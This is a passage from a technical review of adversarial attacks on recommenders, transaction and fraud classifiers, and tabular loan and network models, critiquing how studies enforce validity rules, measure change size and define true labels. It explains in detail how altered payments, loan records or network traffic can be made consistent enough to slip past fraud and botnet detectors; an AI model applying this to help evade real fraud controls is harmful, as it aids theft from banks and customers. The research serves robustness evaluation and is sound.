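A limit on the number of replaced items also allows changes with very different effects, because it doesn't depend on where the replacements occur. Tan and colleagues tested this on data from Amazon's video category with SASRec, a recommender that weighs all items in a history against one another. Replacing the first or middle item lowered accuracy by less than 3%, but replacing the last one lowered it by about 23%.

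An attacker may also find the end of a history easier to change. Malicious software in a browser can add a click today, but replacing a film someone watched last year requires altering a stored record. Yue and colleagues let their attack choose any position, which makes it a hard test for the model but assumes a more capable attacker.

### How closely the added items resemble real behaviour

Zhang and colleagues address the weakness of relying on learned vectors alone. Their attack, which is meant to raise a target item in the recommendation list, scores each candidate item by how strongly it should promote the target and how often the two occur together in real histories. In their example, a purely gradient-based attack adds a smart speaker to promote running headphones, whereas their method adds other sports headphones.

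The published algorithm gives preference to candidates that occur together with the target but does not strictly require this. It also admits candidates that score well on promotion alone, and a strong promotion score can outweigh weak evidence from real histories.

Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 0.93 to 0.98 against recommenders whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. The preference for realistic items added little to these rates. In one MovieLens-1M test with BERT4Rec, another recommender, it raised the success rate from 0.817 to 0.819, while a better imitation of the target model raised it to 0.837. The preference's small effect suggests that the attacker can choose more ordinary items without weakening the attack, as one would hope with a realism measure.

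The evidence that the added items are more ordinary comes from a single MovieLens user. To promote the film *Montana*, the older method added it three times among westerns and films from the 1930s. The new method added it twice, along with crime films, dramas and sequels, and Zhang and colleagues rate the result as highly stealthy. But it also added two other films twice each, so the new list has three repeated entries, one more than the old list. MovieLens records one rating per user for each film, so a search for duplicates would expose both lists. The experiments report no detection rate, although the abstract claims a better evasion rate. A convincing test would mix many altered histories with real ones and measure how often people or a detector could tell them apart.

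### A new recommendation may be right

The true label for an altered history is hard to define because no one made that sequence of choices. Suppose a woman watched five westerns and then a sixth, and an attacker replaces the fifth with a musical in her history. If malware made the change, her taste is the same and the sixth western is still a good answer. If she had chosen the musical herself, she might have been losing interest in westerns, and a recommender that offered more musicals could be right.

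The model receives the same list in both cases. The right answer depends on how the list came about, so no oracle can determine it from the altered list alone. This problem is more fundamental than the one in bin packing, where the list of sizes determines which rule performs best. One could check what real people with histories close to the altered one chose next, but this would give the likely answer for such people, not for the woman in the example.

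Tan and colleagues argue that major changes in a history should eventually lead to different recommendations, so they imitate misclicks by replacing items with similar ones. Someone's taste hasn't changed if she opens an unwanted video and immediately goes back, so keeping the old label is reasonable. The argument is weaker for an arbitrary replacement that merely has a similar vector.

### Instability and error

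A model is unstable if a small change in the history greatly changes its output, and it makes an error if the new output is wrong. An unstable recommender can still be right, for instance when a viewer's taste really has changed. In that case, a perfectly stable recommender can be wrong because its recommendations didn't change.

Yue and colleagues evaluate attacks meant to spoil recommendations by comparing the new output with the item the person actually chose next. This measures error, assuming the person's taste stayed the same. For attacks that promote a particular item, they measure only how high that item ranks. On MovieLens-1M, the promotion attack on NARM raised the promoted films' NDCG@10 from 0.074 to 0.285. This shows that an attacker can steer the output, but some viewers might have liked the promoted films. Zhang and colleagues also measure promotion.

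Du and colleagues measure both effects. Their attack differs in that the recommender is retrained on the altered histories, so the added items change the model itself. With NARM on MovieLens-1M, the promoted films' NDCG@10 rose from 0.064 to 0.274, while the share of people whose real next film was in the top ten fell from 65.4% to 61.7%. Adding random films along with the promoted ones had less effect on promotion, raising NDCG@10 only to 0.069, but harmed accuracy more, reducing that share to 51.6%.

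A defence that makes a recommender more stable could also make it slower to follow a real change in taste. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem with digit classifiers that kept their answer after the digit had changed. There is some evidence that recommenders can avoid this problem. Adversarial training reduced the average loss of NDCG@10 under Yue and colleagues' attack by about a third. On unaltered histories, the score changed by less than 0.01 for three of the four recommenders and fell from 0.601 to 0.576 for the fourth, NARM. Tan and colleagues' training, which disturbs later items more strongly, improved accuracy on unaltered histories in all their tests. These results are averages, so recommendations could still be worse for the few people whose tastes change abruptly.

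### Payments added to a bank history

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers on four datasets, two of which are labelled with the client's age group. Purchases don't affect a client's age, so this label stays correct however many payments the attacker adds. The label is less certain to stay correct when the task is to predict whether a client will default, because heavy spending could make default more likely.

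Fursov and colleagues note that an attacker can often only add payments to the end of a payment history, since the bank already holds the earlier ones. Adding two payments changed many predictions, even when the attacker had only a substitute model trained on other clients. Their best attack of this kind scored 0.12 on one age dataset, 0.45 on the other and 0.55 on a dataset of clients who might leave the bank, where lower scores mean a stronger attack.

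They describe this score as the share of clients still classified correctly, but their formula counts all predictions that stay the same, whether right or wrong. The results fit the formula better, since in one experiment the score under attack was 0.82, although the model classified only 66.8% of clients correctly without an attack. The figures therefore seem to measure how often an attack changes the model's predictions. The figures don't give the number of errors, even for age, where the true label is certain.

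Limiting the payment amount did little to restrain the attack. When Fursov and colleagues added one payment and raised its maximum amount from 300 to 100,000, the score stayed between 0.01 and 0.20 with no steady trend. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the merchant category, so a cheap purchase in the right category can have as much effect as an expensive one.

A separate classifier distinguished altered histories from real ones with at least 96.7% accuracy for both attacks tested that add payments at the end. One of these attacks also kept reusing a few merchant categories. Under a model of ordinary payment sequences, its histories had a perplexity of 17.8, compared with 7.5 for histories with categories picked uniformly at random (higher perplexity means the model considers a sequence less likely). An attack that replaced payments throughout the history, using categories drawn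 from such a model, was much harder to detect, although adding payments at the end is a more realistic capability for an attacker.

*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which participants attacked models that predict default from at least 300 payments per client. Participants could change up to ten payments, and each new amount had to lie within the range already seen for its merchant category. A program checked each payment separately, so it would accept ten luxury hotel bills for a client who has never travelled.

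The organisers measured ROC AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random client who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5. With full access to the model, the best attack reduced the AUC from about 0.69 to 0.25, so the model usually rated the client who repaid as the greater risk. Attacks without access to the model lowered the AUC by only about 0.05 on average. By contrast, ten random changes barely affected the original model, lowering its AUC from 0.704 to 0.701.

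### One payment, several totals

Fraud detection classifies a single payment instead of the whole client. The true label depends on who made the payment, so a thief who lowers the amount or waits an hour has still committed fraud. The label is therefore easier to preserve than with recommendations, but the record is harder to keep valid because banks add columns that summarise other payments.

Suppose someone uses a card to pay 40 at 10:00, 60 at 10:20 and 100 at 10:50. With each payment, the bank stores the card's total for the past hour, including that payment. The table shows how these totals change if the attacker either reduces the 60 to 20 or delays the payment of 60 until 11:10.

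| Payment | Original total | Middle payment reduced to 20 | Middle payment delayed to 11:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at 10:00 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 at 10:20 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| 100 at 10:50 | 200 | 160 | 140 |

Each change alters two totals. After the delay, the payment of 60 comes last, and its total includes the 100 but no longer the 40. An attacker who reduced the amount to 20 and updated only that payment's record would leave a total of 200 at 10:50, although payments of 40, 20 and 100 add up to 160. Checking such a total requires the card's history, whereas checking an equation within one record requires only that record.

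Cause and effect add domain constraints. If the shop refunded the 60 at 10:55, delaying the purchase to 11:10 would put the refund before the purchase. Reducing the purchase to 20 would make the refund larger than the price.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) explains the problem with changing a derived column directly. Raising a card's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12 requires seven more payments in that period. If the attacker moves them there from other times, other totals change too, and no set of payments may match all the new column values.

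*Foe for Fraud* (2025) shows such a direct change to a fraudulent payment whose columns include mathematical combinations of other, undisclosed payment details. The attack shifted each combination by about 2.2, moving one from −2.14 to −4.34. It also shifted the time by 2.2, which is hardly visible in a value of 48,884. The paper concludes that the attack targets the abstract columns instead of the raw details. A simpler explanation is that every column moved by the same amount, which is large relative to the combinations but tiny relative to the time. The example doesn't establish that a real payment could produce the new values.

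### Carrying a change through to the totals

Melo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, base their attack on changes a fraudster can make. The attack may alter a payment's amount, time, location or network details, or use another card. It then updates the columns calculated from those details. For example, if a card's hourly total is 1,200 and the current payment drops from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150.

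Changing a payment's time is harder because different payments may then fall within the hour. Recomputing every total during training would be slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate some of them. For a busy merchant, they look up the average total at the new time. For a card with few payments, they estimate totals with a model trained on exactly recomputed examples, and they discard the columns that this model estimates badly. The remaining estimates can be slightly wrong, so an altered record may not exactly match any possible history. The updates they describe apply only to the altered payment, not to later payments whose totals include it.

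One approach limits each attack by its cost to the fraudster, using values chosen after interviews with experts. Changing the network details costs 3 points, changing the amount costs up to 26, and switching to a completely different card costs 49. Switching cards is an ordinary step for a fraudster with several stolen cards, even though it resets many totals at once and would be a huge change by any norm on the columns.

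The dataset had about 180 million payments, and the experiments used the roughly 34 million made without the physical card. The original model caught 58% of frauds while flagging 1% of legitimate payments. A random search for changes got about 20% to 80% of the attacked frauds past it, depending on the cost limit. Under the most aggressive attacks, the model did no better than guessing. Training on altered frauds prevented losses of about 30% under moderate attacks, but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

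These attacks may be stronger than most thieves could manage, because the search has access to the model's score and the card's totals. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) separates the details thieves control, such as the amount, from those they know but can't control and those they don't know. Thieves usually don't know the totals, since they rarely have a stolen card's payment history. They also have a limited number of cards and may lose one with every failed attempt.

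Lunghi and colleagues argue that a fraudster does not need to make payments look ordinary to people, because investigators see only the few that the system flags. At the bank described by Simonetto and colleagues, by contrast, staff checked cases by hand. A payment needs to look plausible to a person only if a person will see it, but the automatic system checks every payment, including its totals.

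## Loan and network records: keeping columns consistent with one another

A program can check many rules from a single record, without the history needed to check a card's hourly total. For example, a loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term. If an attacker changes only the amount, the instalment no longer matches the other columns, and the record can't describe a real loan.

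Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, introduced a small language for writing rules about how columns must relate, so that different attacks can use the same rules. An attack's success depends heavily on how it uses them. On one loan dataset, a network keeps all its accuracy under one attack that uses the rules but loses nearly all of it under another.

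### Four kinds of rule

Two datasets recur in this work. LCLD contains loans from the American lender Lending Club, and its true label is whether the borrower repaid the loan or the lender wrote it off. CTU-13 contains network traffic from a university, some of it from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. In their 2024 paper, Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules for such data into four kinds:

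| Kind | What the rule fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | Which columns the attacker cannot change | 19 LCLD columns that the lender controls |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest value of a column | No loan larger than the largest in the training data |
| Type | Whether a column holds any number, whole numbers or categories | A count of accounts is a whole number |
| Relation | How columns depend on one another | A website's hostname is no longer than its full address |

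Immutability describes attacker capability, while bounds, types and relations describe validity.

A relation compares two expressions with a sign such as = or ≤. The expressions combine columns and constants by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Simple rules can be joined into longer ones with "and" and "or". For example, the rule that an address containing "http" must also contain a slash is written as "the count of http is 0, or the count of slashes is above 0". An expression can also refer to a column's original value, so a rule can let a botnet operator add network connections but not remove any.

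*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) puts the task more compactly. The attacker looks for the smallest ‖δ‖₂ such that

g(x + δ) ≤ b and y · f(x + δ) < 0

Here y is +1 or −1, the sign of f gives the model's answer, and each entry of g, together with the matching entry of b, expresses one rule. An equation can be written as two inequalities, one in each direction.

The instalment rule in LCLD is such an equation:

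I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

L is the amount of the loan, R the monthly interest rate, T the number of months and I the monthly instalment. A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month gives an instalment of about 332.14. If the attacker raises the loan to 10,100, the instalment must rise to about 335.46. A record with the new amount and the old instalment is impossible, even though the instalment is off by only 3.32. A program that checks this rule needs a small tolerance because lenders round instalments to the cent, but 3.32 is far more than rounding can explain.

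### Discarding invalid records

The simplest way for an evaluator to enforce the rules is to run an ordinary attack and keep only the altered records x′ with G(x′) = 1, where G(x′) is 1 if x′ obeys all the rules and 0 otherwise.

This may leave no altered records. In the 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues used a standard gradient attack designed for images. It misled their network on 22.2% of the loans and all of the botnet records, but none of the altered records obeyed the rules. When an attack changes every column separately, the resulting record can still satisfy an inequality by chance, but it will almost never satisfy an equation.

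They also passed the altered records to a solver, a program that searches for a nearby record satisfying every rule. It found valid versions of all the botnet records, but the model classified every one correctly. The solver enforced the rules without using the model, so it undid the changes that had made the attack work.

### Penalties for broken rules

Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) includes the rules in the quantity that the attack maximises:

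L(θ, x + δ, y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is one rule. Its penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far the record is from obeying it:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | The difference between a and b, ignoring its sign |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a is one of several listed values | The distance from a to the nearest listed value |
| Both of two rules | The sum of their penalties |
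| At least one of two rules | The smaller of their penalties |

The loan of 10,100 with the old instalment has a penalty of 3.32. If the same record listed 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total, the penalty would increase by 2. The sum adds an amount of money to a number of accounts, so the weight of each rule depends on the scale of its columns.

A penalty discourages broken rules but does not forbid them, so a large gain in the loss can outweigh a small violation. On LCLD, the 2021 version of CPGD found valid records for 61.7% of the loans and misleading records for 22.0%, but it found records that were both valid and misleading for only 9.9%. It never succeeded on CTU-13, where each of the 360 relations adds a term to the formula. Simonetto and colleagues explain that the gradients of these terms can point in opposite directions.

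### Recomputing the dependent columns

Constrained adaptive projected gradient descent (CAPGD), an attack that Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the penalties and adds a repair operator. After each step, for every rule of the form "column = expression", the operator replaces the column's value with the value of the expression. If a step produces a loan of 10,100 with an instalment of 331, the operator changes the instalment to 335.46. The 2021 method already included a repair step, but only for rules whose penalties were too irregular for the gradient to use.

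The attack still handles inequalities through penalties, since the operator doesn't repair them. The operator runs after the attack has trimmed the change to the norm limit, so recomputing a column can make the record exceed the limit. A final check therefore accepts a record only if it satisfies every rule, stays within the limit and misleads the model.

CAPGD also chooses its starting points and steps differently. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the limit, and each step keeps some of the previous step's direction. The first step size is twice the limit. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if progress has stalled, for instance if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the score.

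### Searching with three goals

MOEVA, which also dates from 2021, needs no gradient and so works on random forests as well as on neural networks. It is an evolutionary search, like the one Hart and colleagues used for packing lists, but instead of a single fitness score it has three quantities to reduce:

- g₁ is the model's probability for the original class.
- g₂ is the distance from the original record.
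- g₃ is the sum of the penalties.

A result counts only if g₁ is below the model's decision threshold, g₂ is within the norm limit and g₃ is exactly zero. The search starts with copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules. It changes only the mutable columns and gives priority to candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on all three quantities. A record that the model misclassifies can therefore stay in the search even if it breaks a rule, and contribute to a valid record later.

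MOEVA succeeded on 97.5% of the loans, compared with 9.9% for CPGD, and on all of the botnet records. It needed many more rounds for the botnet records, succeeding on 12.9% of them after 100 rounds and 99.5% after 500. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues combined the two approaches in the constrained adaptive attack (CAA), which runs the fast CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails.

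### Rules mined from data

All these methods need someone to write the rules, which takes knowledge of the field. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, describe a system that extracts them from the training data instead. It looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of comparisons that should never hold together for a pair of records. For loans, one such constraint could be that, at the same rate and term, a larger loan never has an equal or smaller instalment:

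not (L > L′ and R = R′ and T = T′ and I ≤ I′)

If the stored data contains a loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 332.14, this rule rejects a loan of 10,100 with the same instalment. But it accepts a loan of 10,100 with an instalment of 333, which is still wrong. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that denial constraints cannot represent complicated arithmetic between columns.

The attack's first stage uses gradients to mislead the model while keeping whole numbers whole and categories intact. It may move each numerical column by at most one thirtieth of its range, and a variant also tries to change as few columns as possible. The second stage uses a solver called Z3 to make the record obey the mined rules. It holds most of the altered record constant and frees some columns for new values, starting with those that appear in the fewest rules. The system searches for the smallest number of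 free columns that works, since every further change may undo the attack.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the quality of the rules on records of a bank's marketing calls. They counted how many real records the rules accept, and how many impossible ones they catch after someone breaks a known rule on purpose:

| Mined rules | Real records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
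| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They used the set of 5,000, which wrongly rejects about one real record in nine and misses a quarter of the broken ones. Even among the four known rules, one tests plausibility rather than validity. It requires a student to be single and no older than 35, which holds for 99.8% of the records, but a married student of 40 can exist.

In the more convincing test, Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to rebuild 11 real phishing websites by hand so that each page's columns matched the values the attack had proposed. They got up to about 55% of the sites past the detector, more than with earlier attacks. However, the mined rules did not contribute to this, since a version of the attack that only kept the number of changed columns low did as well without them. The mining had found coarse rules, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than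 characters, but missed subtler links between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink.

### When a rule is missing or wrong

Anyone who writes or mines a list of rules can check for false ones by running the list on unmodified data, because real records satisfy every correct rule. This check can't find missing rules, since real records satisfy those too. Finding them takes an expert or an attempt to build the real object a record describes.

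If the evaluator discards invalid records after the attack, a missing rule lets impossible records count as successes, and an overly strict rule discards attacks that someone could carry out. The LCLD bounds are too strict because they are the extremes in the training data, and a later applicant could ask for more than the maximum.

A missing rule does more harm when the attack uses the rules during its search. CPGD and MOEVA search for records that mislead the model without raising the penalty for broken rules, and that penalty doesn't cover rules that were never written down. A false rule makes them avoid records that could exist, and may make them fail altogether if the original record breaks it.

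A wrong equation does the most harm when the repair operator uses it. Suppose someone enters the formula for simple interest, which gives an instalment of 377.78 on the loan of 10,000. CAPGD would write a wrong instalment into every record it produces, and the final check would accept them all because it uses the same formula. CaFA has a similar weakness, because its mining allows up to 1% of the training records to break each rule, but its solver enforces every rule without exception. When the evaluation also uses the mined rules to decide which records are valid, any errors in the rules carry over into the results, which is why the attempt to rebuild real websites is useful.

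### One network, 68.3% or 0.2%

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues tested five kinds of neural network, attacking only records from the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as loans that the lender later wrote off. The table gives robust accuracy, with LCLD in the first five rows and botnet traffic in the last.

| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
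| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet (botnets) | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RLN would have seemed completely robust if tested only with CPGD. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid altered record as correctly classified, so accuracy stayed at 68.3% because CPGD found no valid alteration that made RLN misclassify a loan, whereas CAPGD found one for nearly every loan.

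The repair operator explains only part of the difference. Without repair at each step, CAPGD still reduced RLN's robust accuracy to 5.3%. Repair mattered more for TabNet, whose robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4% without it. Removing the operator made almost no difference on a dataset of web addresses, whose published example rules are inequalities and if-then conditions.

CPGD also could not move far. All the attacks of this kind ran for ten steps, and under the published schedule CPGD's first step is a tenth of the norm limit and each later step is a tenth of the one before. If the steps have those lengths, the ten together cover about 11% of the permitted distance. In the 2021 experiments, CPGD ran for 1,000 steps. It might have had a few successes here too with a longer run, though the networks and limits also differed.

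The botnet results also depend on the number of search rounds. RLN had a robust accuracy of 94.0% and VIME 40.8% after 100 rounds, but both fell to zero after 1,000.

A defence from the 2021 paper may seem stronger than it is because of a weakness in the attack. Simonetto and colleagues added new columns, each recording whether exactly one of two existing columns is at or above its average. They retrained the network with these columns and required the attacker to keep them consistent. MOEVA's success rate fell from 97.5% to 80.4% on loans and from 100% to zero on botnet traffic. However, a real attacker would not have to calculate these columns, because the defender's software does that for every record it receives. The extra rules make the search harder but do not restrict what a real attacker can do, so an attack that recomputed the columns might recover much of its success.

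### Three protocols for the same attack

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, isolate the effect of enforcement by keeping the data, the model, the norm limit and the type of attack the same. They compare three protocols, the last of which has two versions:

- Protocol A runs the attack without any rules and counts everything.
- Protocol B takes the same altered records and discards the invalid ones.
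- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step: x ← Π(Proj(x + Δ)), where Δ is the step, Proj enforces the norm limit and Π repairs the columns.
- Protocol C2 also freezes the columns that the attacker can't change. It multiplies each entry of the step by a mask, m, which is 1 for a mutable column and 0 for an immutable one.

Zeng and colleagues say that protocols A and B use unmodified CAPGD. But neither protocol enforces any rules during the attack, so CAPGD must be running without its penalties and repair operator.

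A valid success is an altered record that obeys all the written rules and changes the model's prediction. The table gives the average number of valid successes over three runs against an undefended neural network. IEEE-CIS contains online payments, and Sparkov contains simulated card payments.

| Dataset | B: discard afterwards | C1: repair at each step | C2: repair and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
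| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On LCLD, the number of valid successes rises from fewer than four to more than 2,800 with the same model and norm limit. Protocol B measures how often an attack that ignores the rules satisfies them by chance, so it does not estimate what an attacker who knows the rules could do.

The mask helps the attack on LCLD even though it takes options away. The published results suggest that it helps by keeping the altered records valid. C1 and C2 both changed about 2,830 predictions, but only 73% of the altered records were valid under C1, compared with all of them under C2. The repair in C1 mainly recalculates the instalment, so the attack can still break other rules, such as the one that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. The mask freezes columns that a borrower can't edit, such as the credit bureau's records, and this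 also keeps them consistent. The columns that a borrower can influence, such as the loan amount, were apparently enough to change the predictions.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask leaves the attacker few useful changes. C1 changed about 200 predictions, nearly half of them with valid records, while C2 changed only about four. Zeng and colleagues explain that this model relies mainly on columns that a person making a payment can't alter, such as the company's internal risk data. Most of the successes under C1 therefore needed valid changes that the attacker couldn't make. This conclusion depends on the mask, which the researchers drew up themselves and describe as conservative.

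On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the norm limit also prevents the attacker from switching one category to another, such as one type of card to another, even where the mask would allow it. The limit allows each entry to change by at most 0.1, so the original category's entry stays at 0.9 or above and the others stay at 0.1 or below. The repair then turns the blurred category back into a proper one by setting its largest entry to 1 and the others to 0, which always restores the original category.

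Protocol B can also distort comparisons between models. In a separate test on IEEE-CIS with a gradient-free attack, the neural network did best of three models under Protocol A and worst under Protocol B. It scored 0.432 under B and 0.433 with no attack, so the ranking under B seems to reflect mainly how well each model handles ordinary payments.

### Training on impossible records

Attacks that produce valid records are slow, so defenders would save time if they could train on invalid records instead. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on three tasks. They trained models on unrealistic examples and then attacked the models with realistic ones. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack.

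| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (one of three sets) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews (one of three text sets) | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Malicious software | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Every unrealistic botnet record broke the rules, but training on these records still protected the model completely. Both attacks moved the records in similar directions and changed the same column most, the number of bytes sent from one network port, so a model that stops relying on that column resists both.

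The realistic malware attack altered actual program files and ran them in an isolated environment to check that they still worked. Training on invalid feature rows gave almost no protection against this attack, even with four times as many rows. Training on rows from MOEVA, which obeyed every written rule, did no better, at 75.8%. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a realistic example must obey the rules, but that this is not enough, because it may be impossible to build a program with those features.

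The realistic changes were also large. On average, they moved a program about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program that the model recognised, while MOEVA's changes covered about 2% of that distance. A defender who trains only on small changes to the feature rows would never train on anything close to the realistic changes.

### Models that learn from a table in the prompt

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. They take a set of labelled records and a new record as input, and predict the new record's label without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with CAA. They took the datasets and the conventional models for comparison from TabularBench, a public benchmark with written rules, attacks that enforce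 them and a ranking of deep-learning models for tables. They did not use CaFA, because its rule mining can't handle the number of rules in these datasets.

| Model | Loans: no attack → CAA | Web addresses: no attack → CAA | Intensive care: no attack → CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
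| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models are about as vulnerable as XGBoost, a standard method for tables, and much more vulnerable than STG. An attacker does not need access to the foundation models to mislead them. Loan records that Djilani and colleagues altered to mislead VIME reduced TabPFNv2 to 9.9% and TabICL to 8.8%, about as low as the direct attacks did.

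Djilani and colleagues also defended these models without changing the network, by replacing some of the labelled records in the prompt with adversarial versions. This raised robust accuracy on loans from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, still well below the 81.5% they report for STG after conventional adversarial training.

### A valid record can have a new label

Suppose the applicant for 10,000 asks for 5,000 instead, with the instalment recalculated to 166.07. The new record satisfies the equation, and the applicant is free to make the change. But a smaller loan is easier to repay, so if the model's prediction changes from "will default" to "will repay", the new prediction may be correct.

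None of the four kinds of rule can settle this, because they determine which records can exist, not what happens to the borrower afterwards. The norm limits used here are too large to help much. If the columns run from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 study, the 2024 limit of 0.5 allows a stated income to change by half its range. As with viewing histories, the label also depends on how the change came about, because a real rise in income may change the borrower's ability to repay, but a false report of one does not.

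The original label is more likely to stay correct for botnet traffic and phishing pages than for loans, as it was for fraudulent payments. A phishing page with a longer address is still a phishing page as long as it works, and Ben-Tov and colleagues confirmed that their rebuilt pages looked the same as the originals. For loans, the drop from 68.3% to 0.2% shows that valid changes can reverse nearly all of the network's correct predictions of default, but some of the new predictions may be correct.

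FraudBench's count of valid successes is even further from a count of errors, because it includes every changed prediction, even one that corrects an earlier mistake. The defence for foundation models also relies on the old labels. It puts altered loans into the prompt as examples of default, so if some of those borrowers would have repaid, the model learns from wrong labels.

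## Loan and credit records: deciding how much change is small

Written rules determine whether a loan record is valid, but a valid record may still be very different from the original. Researchers therefore also measure the size of the change, and many want it small enough for a lender to overlook.

He, Ouyang and colleagues' 2025 comparison of attacks on tabular data, *TabAttackBench*, illustrates such a change with an application from German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications. The caption calls the changes "minor yet realistic".

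| Column | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Term | 24 months | 31.3 months |
| Amount | 2,384 marks | 4,606 marks |
| Age | 64 | 58.6 |
| Model's prediction | No default | Default |

The loan has nearly doubled. Even without interest, the monthly repayment rises from 99 to 147 marks, and the applicant's bank account is overdrawn in both versions. A larger loan with higher repayments is harder to pay back, so "default" may be the right answer for the altered record, but nobody can check because the bank never made that loan.

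It is also unclear who would make these changes. The model was already going to approve the applicant, who gains nothing from a refusal and can't lower their age by five years. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) assumes a more believable attacker for the same dataset, a rejected applicant who edits the application to get it accepted. That attacker can't change age, credit history, guarantors, or the column for personal status and sex.

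### How scaling shrinks a change

He and colleagues rescale every numerical column to run from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

German Credit loans range from 250 to 18,424 marks, so an increase of 2,222 marks is only 0.12 of that range. The changes in term and age are 0.11 and 0.10. By this measure, almost doubling the loan is only a slightly larger change than lowering the applicant's age by five years.

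The result depends heavily on the largest loan in the data. If another customer had borrowed 100,000 marks, this applicant's same increase would count as 0.02. Dividing instead by the column's standard deviation, a measure of its spread, makes a single extreme value matter less. The increase is then 0.79 standard deviations, which seems more substantial.

Measuring changes as percentages would show that the loan grew by 93%, but percentages depend on where a column's zero lies. Reducing the age from 64 to 58.6 is a change of 8%. If the lender stored the year of birth instead, the same change might take it from 1930 to 1935.4, which is a change of 0.3%.

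A limit based on the columns' typical values would have the same defect. It would depend on how the lender records age, which shouldn't affect whether a change is plausible. Suppose a rule accepts a record if its total change is at most a tenth of the sum of the column medians. With a median age of 33 and a median term of 18 months, the limit is 5.1, so the rule rejects a record with 7.3 months added to the term. If the lender replaces age with year of birth, with a median of about 1961, the limit rises to about 198 and the rule accepts the same change.

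Two studies set the limit by experimenting on models, not by asking what a lender would regard as a small change. For *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues tried a range of limits on each dataset, noted where the attacks stopped becoming more successful, and used the most common value across datasets, 0.3, for the three attacks with a fixed cap. On German Credit, a limit of 0.3 would let a loan of 2,384 marks grow to about 7,800 and an applicant's age change by almost 17 years. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending, uses 0.1, the middle of the settings it tested.

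### Which columns an expert would inspect

Counting the altered columns avoids the problem of scale but ignores how much each column changes. The altered application above has three altered columns. Raising only the loan, from 2,384 to the maximum of 18,424 marks, alters one column, so it would count as the smaller change.

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider what a suspicious expert would look at. They expect a loan officer to check income carefully and pay little attention to, say, the number of pets. An attacker should therefore leave income alone and change the pets, even if this takes a larger change. They measure how noticeable a change r is by giving every column j a weight vⱼ for its importance to the expert:

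d(r) = ‖(v₁r₁, …, vₙrₙ)‖²

The LowProFool attack starts with the unchanged record and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the model's loss for the answer the attacker wants plus λ times the weighted size of the change. A larger λ makes the attack avoid important columns more strongly. Each value must stay within its column's observed range. The attack keeps the record with the smallest weighted change among those that get the answer the attacker wants.

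The table compares LowProFool with DeepFool, an image attack that sets no fixed cap on the size of a change and looks for the shortest way across the model's decision boundary. It gives the share of predictions changed and the average size of the successful changes, listing LowProFool first.

| Dataset | Predictions changed | Unweighted size | Weighted size |
|---|---|---|---|
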